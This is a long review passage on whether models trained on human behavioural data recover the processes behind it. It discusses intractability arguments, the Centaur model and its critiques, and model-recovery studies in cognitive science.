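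No computer can run the ideal learner exactly. Chater and Vitányi, in their paper on ideal learning, left open whether practical approximations would keep its abilities or lose most of them. Language models have since learned from examples to write fluent, grammatical text, so approximations can keep much of the ability, at least when they learn from far more language than any child hears.

### Whether the search is feasible

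Another objection is that even a good predictor may be too hard to find. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from human behaviour. Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data, any learning method she likes, and a limit of K on the size of her program. She draws examples of situations s paired with behaviours b that people show in them. For each s there is a set B_s of appropriate behaviours, out of a set B of all possible ones. With a non-negligible chance of success, she must find a program A for which

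Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time and Dr Ingenia has to do only slightly better.

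The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples of strings labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program labels every string correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, which means that, given standard conjectures, no method can always do it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

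Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. One could solve the puzzle by giving her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours":

1. Run the method several times and collect the programs it produces.
2. Test each program on fresh examples.
3. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Such a method would quickly solve an intractable problem, so it cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately.

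Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem changes partway through the proof. Dr Ingenia's task is first described as learning from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any data that a fast program could generate, including the strings in the puzzle, which have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human data and fail on those strings. Requiring success on every such source of data makes her task harder than the real one, although van Rooij and colleagues regard their idealised conditions as making it easier.

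Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning applies to tasks that are known to be learnable. The proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", although networks learned to classify photographs years ago. It would even apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is easy to learn.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard for the data at hand. Finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions is intractable in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, who proved that training a network with only two hidden units and one output is intractable in the worst case. Engineers still routinely train far larger networks because they don't need to succeed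 on every possible set of examples.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim about human data. The theorem does show that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples, but, as he notes, computer scientists already knew this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves a related result for certain classes of functions, on the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve even with random guessing. So even when there are enough examples to determine the answer, there may be no feasible way to find it.

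Guerzhoy points out that neither side has proved whether human behaviour is hard to learn. The success of language models is evidence that much of it isn't. They often give sensible replies to questions they have never seen, whereas a random string of words almost never makes sense, so they seem to pass Dr Ingenia's very easy test over a wide range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that more rigorous tests expose large differences between models and people, and that the difficulty of learning grows with the complexity of the situations. They may be right about the differences, but their formal test requires only results slightly better than chance. Their claim about difficulty would need a proof about human data.

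Some human data are hard to learn. No feasible learner can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message itself, and the list of hashes in Yudkowsky's example is hard to predict for a similar reason. Guerzhoy accepts that a critic could pick out parts of the record that defeat any learner, but he thinks the critic would also have to show that those parts matter.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that evolution produced beings who use language, so anyone who thinks no physical process could feasibly produce such beings must believe they arose by an astronomically unlikely accident. But evolution did not learn from samples of human speech, so its success doesn't show that such samples are enough.

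*intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), a blog post, describes proofs by Patricia Rich and colleagues that it is also intractable to find a function or an algorithm, below a given length, that would explain a set of behavioural data. Again, a problem that is intractable across all possible data may still be tractable for the data people produce. But even a scientist who found such an algorithm would know only that it was short and fitted the data.

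Guerzhoy's own answer to intractability relies on inductive bias. A learner with suitable assumptions can succeed where a blind search may be hopeless. Convolutional networks succeeded with photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images, and the same may be true of language models and human text. But a bias can suit the data without being the one people have. It only has to make good predictors easy to find, even if it doesn't lead to the process that produced the data.

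## Whether predicting human choices shows a shared process

Much of the recent argument about whether a model that predicts people's choices well also works the way people do concerns Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Meta's Llama 3.1, a model trained on text with 70 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), and trained it further on records of psychology experiments.

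Their collection, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training adjusted the new parameters to raise the probability Centaur gave to the keys people had pressed, regardless of whether it reached its predictions the way people make choices.

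### How well Centaur fits

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by log loss, as in next-token prediction, but with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and tossing a coin between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, the same as a predictor that gave every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent. Specialist models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task averaged 0.56, equivalent to 57 per cent, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

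| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Each specialist model used a single set of parameters for everyone, so it described an average participant, while Centaur could adapt to each person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit specialist models to each participant separately.

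The lower three rows of the table come from experiments outside the training data. The "new story" is a version of the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet it reaches. Each ship normally flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. Suppose a ship takes the unusual route and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who keeps track of the routes will take the other ship, because it normally goes to that planet. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version, and it still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets.

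In the slot-machine test, the specialist model did little better than random guessing among the three options, which scores 1.10. The researchers had fitted it to a two-machine task and did not refit it. Centaur had also trained on two-machine tasks, as well as on tasks with more than three machines.

These are good results for predicting behaviour. The results on experiments Centaur was not trained on also give some support to the stronger claim that it has learned part of the function people compute, because it cannot simply have memorised the answers.

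The researchers also used Centaur to account for nearly four million response times. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, so the researchers fitted an equation that converts a model's uncertainty about each choice into a response time. The equation accounted for 87 per cent of the variation when it used Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 77 per cent for the specialist models and 75 per cent for Llama. (These percentages include any differences between groups of responses that the equation fits separately.) But Centaur itself doesn't take longer over hard choices, because the times come from the added equation, as in the kind of theory Pylyshyn objected to.

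### Brain scans

Binz and his team then asked whether learning to predict choices had made Centaur's internal representations more like brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted activity from a model's internal representations, and tested it on a part of the session left out of the fitting. Centaur's representations predicted activity better than Llama's at every layer, and those of a conventional cognitive model did much worse.

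The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to answer. The researchers accept that this may be because Centaur predicts choices well, in which case part of the brain result repeats the behavioural result.

In a second data set, five people had each read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference was not statistically significant at any single layer. The researchers had mainly wanted to check that the extra training did not worsen the results on this data.

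Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models not trained on the two-step task matched brain activity during the task about as well as Centaur did. Some of these models, given only a description of the task's structure, also fitted people's choices about as well. Models and brains that receive the same information about a task may carry similar signals for that reason alone. The scans are therefore weak evidence that Centaur has recovered the physical mechanism, and its makers did not claim that it had.

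Centaur's developers claimed that it can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be put into words. They called it a foundation model of human cognition and left it to future research to turn the model into a unified theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

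### Memory without a limit

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they write that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to a Science news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond in a test of reaction time.

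The reaction-time result is weak evidence because Centaur has no reaction time of its own to measure. It only outputs a number, which can be impossible. The memory result matters more. A person has to hold the digits in mind, whereas a transformer has access to every token still in its input. Psychologists built theories of short-term memory largely to explain why people can hold so little.

Other language models differ from people in a similar way. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models with human participants on standard tasks. Asked to repeat nine digits in order, the models were right 75 per cent of the time and people 33 per cent. Asked to repeat three digits backwards, the models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent. Since the models were better at one task and worse at the other, making them generally more or less able would not make them human-like. The digits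 stayed visible to the models, so their scores do not measure how much they can remember.

Results like these are evidence against Centaur as a model of the function people compute, because that function includes what people do with a list of 20 digits, whether or not such a list was in the training data. They are even stronger evidence against it as a model of the algorithm people use, because limited memory is part of how people carry out many tasks.

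Orr and colleagues, who work on models of the mind with explicit memories and rules, similarly argue that a theory of cognition should rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows for people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling events more easily as time passes. Centaur's training method would fit data showing these patterns as readily as it fits real data, provided the patterns were regular. Its success on real data is therefore less informative about people than the same success by a theory that could have failed.

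### From a predictor to an explanation

Bowers and his colleagues also argue that successfully predicting what people do does not explain it, even if the predictions stay accurate under every manipulation. In the Science story, Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works in a completely different way.

The best answer to this is a case study in the Centaur paper, where the researchers used the model to improve a theory that people can read. Participants in the experiment chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts recommended them. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Given the records, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that participants chose the product with more recommendations and, if there was a tie, followed the best expert.

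This rule, written as a formula, fitted better than the three rules in the original study, but Centaur still fitted much better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer recommendations because a better expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the two-stage rule with a weighted average of counting recommendations and following the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

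This is a real contribution, and the method could work with any accurate predictor. But the formula does not establish the researchers' conclusion that people combine two simple strategies *instead of* adding up weighted recommendations. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the formula for following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal blend of the two therefore gives the same scores as a single sum with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A participant who averages the two strategies will make each choice with the same probability as one who only adds up the recommendations using those weights.

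The data are evidence against the weighted sum in the original study, which used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Centaur helped to find a better description of the function from recommendations to choices, but two different algorithms for computing that function remain possible.

### Taking the task away

A second criticism is that Centaur could do well in many experiments by picking up participants' habits, without modelling what they were trying to do. If someone repeats their last choice 80 per cent of the time, a predictor that uses only this habit scores 0.50, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69.

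Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They took the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the person pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever came before or after.

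Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would perform at chance in the first two conditions and always answer J in the third. With the instructions missing or replaced, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on all four tasks. With only the keys, it did so on two of the four. Its predictions were always significantly better with the original text, so the rest of the text helped. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

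The J test is less damaging than it looks. Human-like choices would be a failure in a model built to follow instructions, but Centaur was trained to predict which key a participant will press next. The altered text still showed the participant pressing other keys on trial after trial. Someone who has ignored an instruction 50 times will probably ignore it again, so a good predictor of that person should not answer J.

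The condition with only the keys is harder to explain away. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also found that Centaur beat specialist models when it had no task, and that it did worse than those models on some other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices. In the Centaur paper, Centaur also lost its lead over the specialist models in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now or later, when it had to predict each choice without seeing the others. Much of its advantage in such experiments seems to come from learning a participant's habits.

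Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's paper by the time it was published. The fullest reply has come from elsewhere. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way and removed parts of the text from 27 experiments, one after another. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

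R = (ln k − loss with the altered text) / (ln k − loss with the original text),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model falls to chance. The right-hand column gives the loss that each value of R would imply for a choice between two options if the original loss were 0.44.

| What the text still contains | R | Loss in the example |
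|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Everything but the full instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Trials with the details blanked out ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Like Liu and Ding, they found that the instructions mattered little. What participants saw and the feedback they received mattered a great deal. Participants' earlier choices were not enough on average.

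They also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each trial was independent of the others, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money depended on the previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions. A predictor that is sensitive to the design of the experiment should behave this way in both cases.

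These results show that such models use at least some information about the task, but not how much a model could predict from habits alone. The models had never seen text with the details blanked out, and they scored worse than guessing, which suggests that the unfamiliar input disrupted their predictions. A model trained from the start only on sequences of keys might do much better. The results also don't establish whether the models and participants share a process, because a predictor can use the same information as a participant and combine it differently.

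### Letting the model play by itself

In all these tests, the model saw what the person had done so far and predicted their next choice. Namazova and colleagues, in the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Sebastian Musslick, asked what happens when a model plays a whole session, with its own earlier choices in place of a person's.

Their example is a game with two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the machines swap without warning. Suppose a player picks the first machine for 54 trials, notices the change and picks the second for the remaining 46. A predictor that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If it plays the game itself, it never switches machines. It fails to capture how players adapt to the swap, which is what the game was designed to study, but this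 barely lowers its prediction score.

The researchers ran Centaur both ways on three tasks.

| Task | Predicting one choice at a time | Playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines that swap | Better than Llama | Switched weakly, and in some runs never |
| Slot machines with one or six free choices | About as good as the specialist model | Did not show the human effect of having more choices left |
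| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | Worse than the specialist model | Made many more errors than people |

Centaur's training included the first two kinds of task but not card sorting. On the first kind, Centaur predicted better than Llama, but Llama switched machines more convincingly when it played alone. So the extra training improved prediction but seems to have made the simulation worse.

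The data in the first task came from a simple learning model, not from people. The model moves its estimate of a machine's value halfway towards each new result, so this test shows only that Centaur failed to adapt as that model does. The second task used human data, and its result conflicts with the Centaur paper. When people have six free choices left instead of one, they are more willing to try a machine they know less about, since they can use what they learn. Binz and his team had also let Centaur play this game, and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and gave unfamiliar machines a similar bonus. Namazova and colleagues instead counted how often it chose the better machine at each stage, and did not find the human pattern. A player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times, so their test is more demanding, but neither group has explained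 the whole difference between the results.

The Centaur paper describes such simulations as a much stronger test than prediction. They give direct evidence of whether a model has learned the function people compute. That function includes how players act after their own earlier mistakes, which a model that only continues human records may not have learned.

### Capability and human-likeness

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models become steadily more human-like as they improve, as one might expect if good prediction came from thinking more like a person. They used Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. It is larger than Psych-101 and includes more children and more people from outside the West.

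Researchers compared base models from three families with versions that had gone through post-training. The base model predicted people's choices better in almost every pair, but the differences were small. The average gap in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

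In successive versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the base models predicted people's choices better each time. The accuracy lost through instruction training also grew.

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-trained model (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on language. A hypothetical puzzle shows how this could happen. Suppose 70 per cent of people give a tempting wrong answer and 30 per cent give the right one. A base model that has learned these proportions has an average loss of 0.61. If post-training raises the probability it assigns to the right answer to 95 per cent, the model becomes much better at the puzzle, but its average loss in predicting people rises to 2.11. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models' top choices also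 matched people's less often. Making the models more confident in the answers they already favoured would not have changed those choices.

Whether a model becomes more human-like as it becomes more capable therefore depends on what its training rewards. Models that predicted text better also predicted people better, as the argument from text prediction would suggest. Training for correct or helpful answers then undid some of that improvement in predicting people. Centaur's extra training instead rewarded matching human choices. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than the model it came from, with an average d of 0.28. This result is the closest its makers have come to answering the charge that Centaur only memorized its training experiments. Zhu, who had proposed the shortcut explanation, is among the paper's authors.

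Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Age may still matter, since the models already had the person's earlier answers. But the result does mean that describing a person to a language model is a poor way to get from a population to an individual. A model prompted to answer as a 35-year-old German may give believable answers without predicting those of any actual 35-year-old German.

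All of this concerns predicting behaviour. A base model that predicts people's reasoning errors may reach them through faulty reasoning of its own, or it may reproduce them as an actress plays someone else's mistakes, without making them itself.

### What a larger model adds

Oh and Gobet mainly asked whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters. They trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. On new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Training on human choices lowered the loss by 0.188 on average across their eight main models, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters lowered it by only 0.019. When they let training adjust more parameters than Centaur's makers did, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their own reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times as large.

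Model size made a large difference on 18 experiments from outside the training data. The eight main models had similar losses on familiar experiments, from 0.509 to 0.537, but their losses on the new ones ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. The largest model in each family did best. Only three of the 14 models beat a 14-billion-parameter base model that had no training on human choices.

This weakens any inference from Centaur's scores on familiar experiments to its inner workings. Networks of very different sizes reach nearly the same score there, apparently because they have all come close to the limit of what the method can extract from those experiments. A good score on new experiments is harder to get and is better evidence of what a model has learned, but it is still evidence about the function being computed, not the steps used to compute it.

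Oh and Gobet describe their models as estimates of a noise ceiling, the best score any theory could reach given how erratic people are. If a theory of memory has a loss of 0.60 and a trained network has a loss of 0.50 on the same data, at least 0.10 of the theory's loss comes from regularities in behaviour that the theory missed. The network can be useful in this way without working like a person, as the case of the four experts shows.

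### Equal scores, different patterns

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which people and AI agents do equally well, then asked whether the details of their behaviour still differ. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with a stake in telling people and AI agents apart, and two had also worked on Centaur.

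The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and collected 50 runs from each of three agents released in 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. For each task, the researchers also recorded measures that psychologists use to study *how* people do the task, such as whether they repeat a choice after a win, which items in a list they forget, and how much they explore before deciding.

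The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish humans from agents. Its score is the probability that it rates a random human as more likely to be human than a random agent, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | From the score alone | From the process measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with matched scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 tasks with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

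So agents can match people's scores while behaving differently during the task. Some of the difference may come from how they used the computer rather than how they think. The agents saw a series of screenshots and sent back commands, while people watched a screen and moved a mouse, and that alone could change the order of their clicks.

The researchers included Centaur in three tasks that they could write out as text. Its average distance from people on the process measures was 0.44 (Cohen's d), compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. The classifier classified Centaur as human in 44 per cent of runs, and no frontier agent in more than 20 per cent. Training on a very large number of human choices had brought Centaur closer to people on measures it was not trained to match. Of all the results on Centaur, this is the best evidence that learning to imitate people's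 choices can make a model resemble them in more than its choices.

Matching people on process measures is still not evidence of a shared algorithm, because the measures are themselves summaries of behaviour. Psychologists have linked them to particular ways of doing a task in humans, but a machine can reproduce them without that link. The researchers demonstrated this by training models directly on the measures. When training penalised a model for departing from the human averages, its distance from people fell to 0.22, half of Centaur's. On a task whose measures it had not trained on, the distance was 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.62 of models that had only imitated choices. If training had given these models the human way of doing the first task, we would expect more of it to carry over to the second.

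## Whether learning recovers the process when the answer is known

Nobody knows what process people use, so researchers can't check Centaur's workings against it. To find out whether a method can recover a hidden process, they have to try it on one they already know. In a model recovery test, they write a program that makes choices, give the method a record of those choices, and see whether it identifies the program.

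These tests use limited and noisy records, whereas the theorems assume unlimited data. If a method fails to find a planted process that was among its candidates, we should put little trust in its results about people. If it succeeds, we learn that it would find such a process in people who had one, but we still don't know whether people have one.

### Twenty vision networks

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested a common way of comparing artificial vision networks with human perception. They used millions of judgments in which people saw photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

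A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. To fit a network to the judgments, the researchers multiplied its lists by an adjustable table of numbers, W. They measured the similarity S of two photographs by multiplying their new lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The chance that someone picks photograph a as the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

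p(a is odd) = e^(S(b,c)/T) / (e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T)),

where T sets how random the choices are. Suppose T is 1 and a network gives a dog and a wolf a similarity of 2, the dog and a bicycle 1, and the wolf and the bicycle 0. It predicts that 67 per cent of people will pick the bicycle, 24 per cent the wolf and 9 per cent the dog.

The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments. People often disagree in this task, and the majority answer of the other participants predicts a person's choice only 67.8 per cent of the time, so the researchers set T to make each network's answers vary as much as people's. They then used each fitted network in turn as the source of a set of synthetic judgments. For each set, they reset all 20 networks, including the source, fitted them to the synthetic judgments and tested them on new images. If the method works, the source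 should predict best.

| Candidate networks | Judgments used for fitting | How often the source predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 20 | 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 20 | 4.2 million | Under 80% |
| 30 | 4.2 million | About 70% |

Guessing among 20 networks would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the method does recover some information about the source. But its accuracy levelled off as the data grew, so more judgments of the same kind probably wouldn't raise it much. Even when identifying only whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer, the method was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

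The errors followed a pattern in which one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often ranked first on data from another network. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank below second place on their own data.

### Why the wrong network can win

Suppose two networks describe objects only by size and furriness. The first gives furriness twice the weight of size, so it represents a mouse as (−1, 2), a horse as (1, 2) and a pebble as (−1, −2). The second gives size twice the weight of furriness, so it represents the same three objects as (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (−2, −1).

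| Similarity | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and horse | 3 | −3 |
| Mouse and pebble | −3 | 3 |
| Horse and pebble | −5 | −5 |

The first network is more likely to pick the pebble as the odd one out, and the second is more likely to pick the horse. A researcher could quickly tell from judgments of these three objects which network had produced them. But if the researcher may adjust the weights to fit the data, either network can be turned into the other by doubling one feature and halving the other. Both then fit any set of judgments equally well, so the researcher can't tell which network produced the judgments, however many there are.

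Real networks differ in more than the weights of their features, so fitting doesn't remove every difference. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in fitting: no fitting, one adjustable weight for each unit of the network, a table that reduces the units to ten new features, and a full table that can mix every unit with every other. For a network with 1,000 units, the full table has a million adjustable numbers. More flexibility made the networks better at predicting human judgments but made the source harder to identify.

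A researcher who chooses the method that best predicts human judgments will therefore choose the full table, which is the worst of the four at identifying the source. When Avitan and Golan used the full table on real human judgments, several networks came close to the 67.8 per cent ceiling, and none did significantly better than all the others.

The source was no easier to identify when the researchers gave every network a table of the same size, which removed any advantage that networks with more units had from their larger tables. A better predictor of failure was how much fitting had changed a network's pattern of similarities. Networks that had to change a lot to match people tended to lose to rivals on the synthetic judgments they had generated. This may be because the fitting procedure penalises large changes. The source has to learn its large change again from those judgments, while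 a rival that started closer to the human pattern needs only a small one.

Another problem with studies of real people is that the human representation isn't among the candidates. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier test in which Yena Han and colleagues used noiseless activity from artificial networks. A measure that involved no fitting ranked the true network first when it was among the candidates, but without it there, the measure could not reliably show whether the true network was a convolutional network or a transformer.

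### Learners with a few internal variables

Recovery has gone better in simple learning tasks. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used networks that carry only a few numbers, often one to four, from each trial to the next. The network updates these numbers after each choice and its result, then uses them to predict the next choice.

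One of their tasks works like the game with two slot machines that swap without warning. Two kinds of learner could each do this task by storing a single number. A value learner stores how much it prefers option A to option B. A reward moves the preference towards the rewarded option, and a failure moves it back towards indifference. A Bayesian learner stores the odds that A is currently the better option, so it treats a failure on A as evidence for B.

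Suppose the better option pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and both learners start fairly sure of A. Each failure on A divides the Bayesian learner's odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If we ignore the chance of a swap during the run, odds of 13 to 1 in favour of A become roughly even after three failures and about 13 to 1 in favour of B after six. The value learner's preference for A shrinks with each failure but never becomes a preference for B.

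Ji-An and colleagues simulated learners of both types and fitted tiny networks to their choices. The best network predicted the choices about as well as the model that had produced them, and it had the same number of internal variables. They also plotted how each result changed a network's preference, and the plots differed between the two types of learner. In these simulations, then, choices alone revealed how many variables a learner used and how it updated them.

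The number of variables matches only if the learner uses no more than it needs. The method looks for the smallest number that predicts behaviour, so it would count one variable in Moore's four-state lamp, as in the two-state lamp. It also finds how a preference changes but not the format the learner stores it in, so Anderson's translations would still work.

Results for real animals and people have to be judged separately, because nobody knows the right answer. A one-variable network fitted to a monkey's choices behaved more like the value learner, since failures moved it towards indifference. In a two-variable network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero, which standard models lacked. Adding this drift to a standard model made it predict the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This is good evidence about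 the function that relates the monkey's past results to its next choice.

People were harder to study because each had completed only 150 to 200 trials, and the networks needed between 500 and 3,000 per subject to beat standard models. The researchers therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's data, with each person labeled, then trained a small network to match the teacher's predictions for one person. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 variables. But the method fills gaps in one person's record with patterns learned from others, so some of what it finds may be true of the group but not of that person.

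### Recovering a rule for learning

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, looked for the rule by which an animal acquires a new skill. In their task, a mouse sees a picture on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to report the side. The chance that it chooses right is

1/(1 + e^(−(ws + b))),

where s is the strength of the picture (negative if it is on the left), w is how much the mouse relies on it, and b is a bias towards one side. A learning rule gives the changes in w and b after each trial. The researchers trained a network to work out these changes from a record of pictures, choices and rewards.

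A single choice provides little evidence. If w rises from 1 to 1.2 and b is zero, the chance of a right turn for a full-strength picture on the right rises only from 73 to 77 per cent. But the evidence adds up over many trials. The rule used to simulate choices increased w only after correct choices, by more for stronger pictures and by less when w was already high. The network found all three features, and its error fell steadily with more data.

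The researchers then planted a rule that also depended on earlier trials, with larger changes after a run of rewards. A network given only the current trial missed this dependence, while one with a memory found it. The network without a memory still returned a learning rule, and a researcher could not have told from that rule that an important part was missing. When the researchers mixed simulated animals that followed different rules, the method recovered a rule in between, just as a group learning curve can fail to describe anyone in the group.

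On data from real mice, the network with a memory best predicted the choices of new animals. Its results suggested that mice also learn more after a run of rewards, and that errors sometimes make their later choices worse. The simulations make the finding about rewards more credible because they show that the method can detect such a dependence.

### Programs as theories

A network's internal numbers can be hard to interpret, so other researchers search for short computer programs that predict behaviour. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly modify such programs, while an evolutionary algorithm kept the ones that fitted best. On data from three species in a reward-learning task, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing models for each species. The processes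 that produced those choices are unknown, so the study could not test whether the programs recovered them, and Castro and colleagues offer the programs as hypotheses.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers first searched for programs that fitted five data sets as well as possible, then for simpler programs that kept at least a set share of the improvement in fit. The best-fitting programs predicted about as well as neural networks but were about 13 times as complex as models written by experts, by a standard measure of the effort needed to understand code. The simplest programs were about 60 per cent as complex as the experts' models, and nearly all the simplified programs still predicted better than those models.

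In one data set, people chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. In the programs, a new reward replaces the stored value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options move towards the average of recent rewards. If someone earns 80 points from an option and then 50 from the same option, its stored value becomes 50, and the earlier 80 affects the next choice only because it raised the values of the other options. The programs therefore predict that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice and that earlier rewards encourage them to switch, whereas standard learning models predict that both encourage repetition. Kasenberg and his team found that people's choices followed the programs' prediction.

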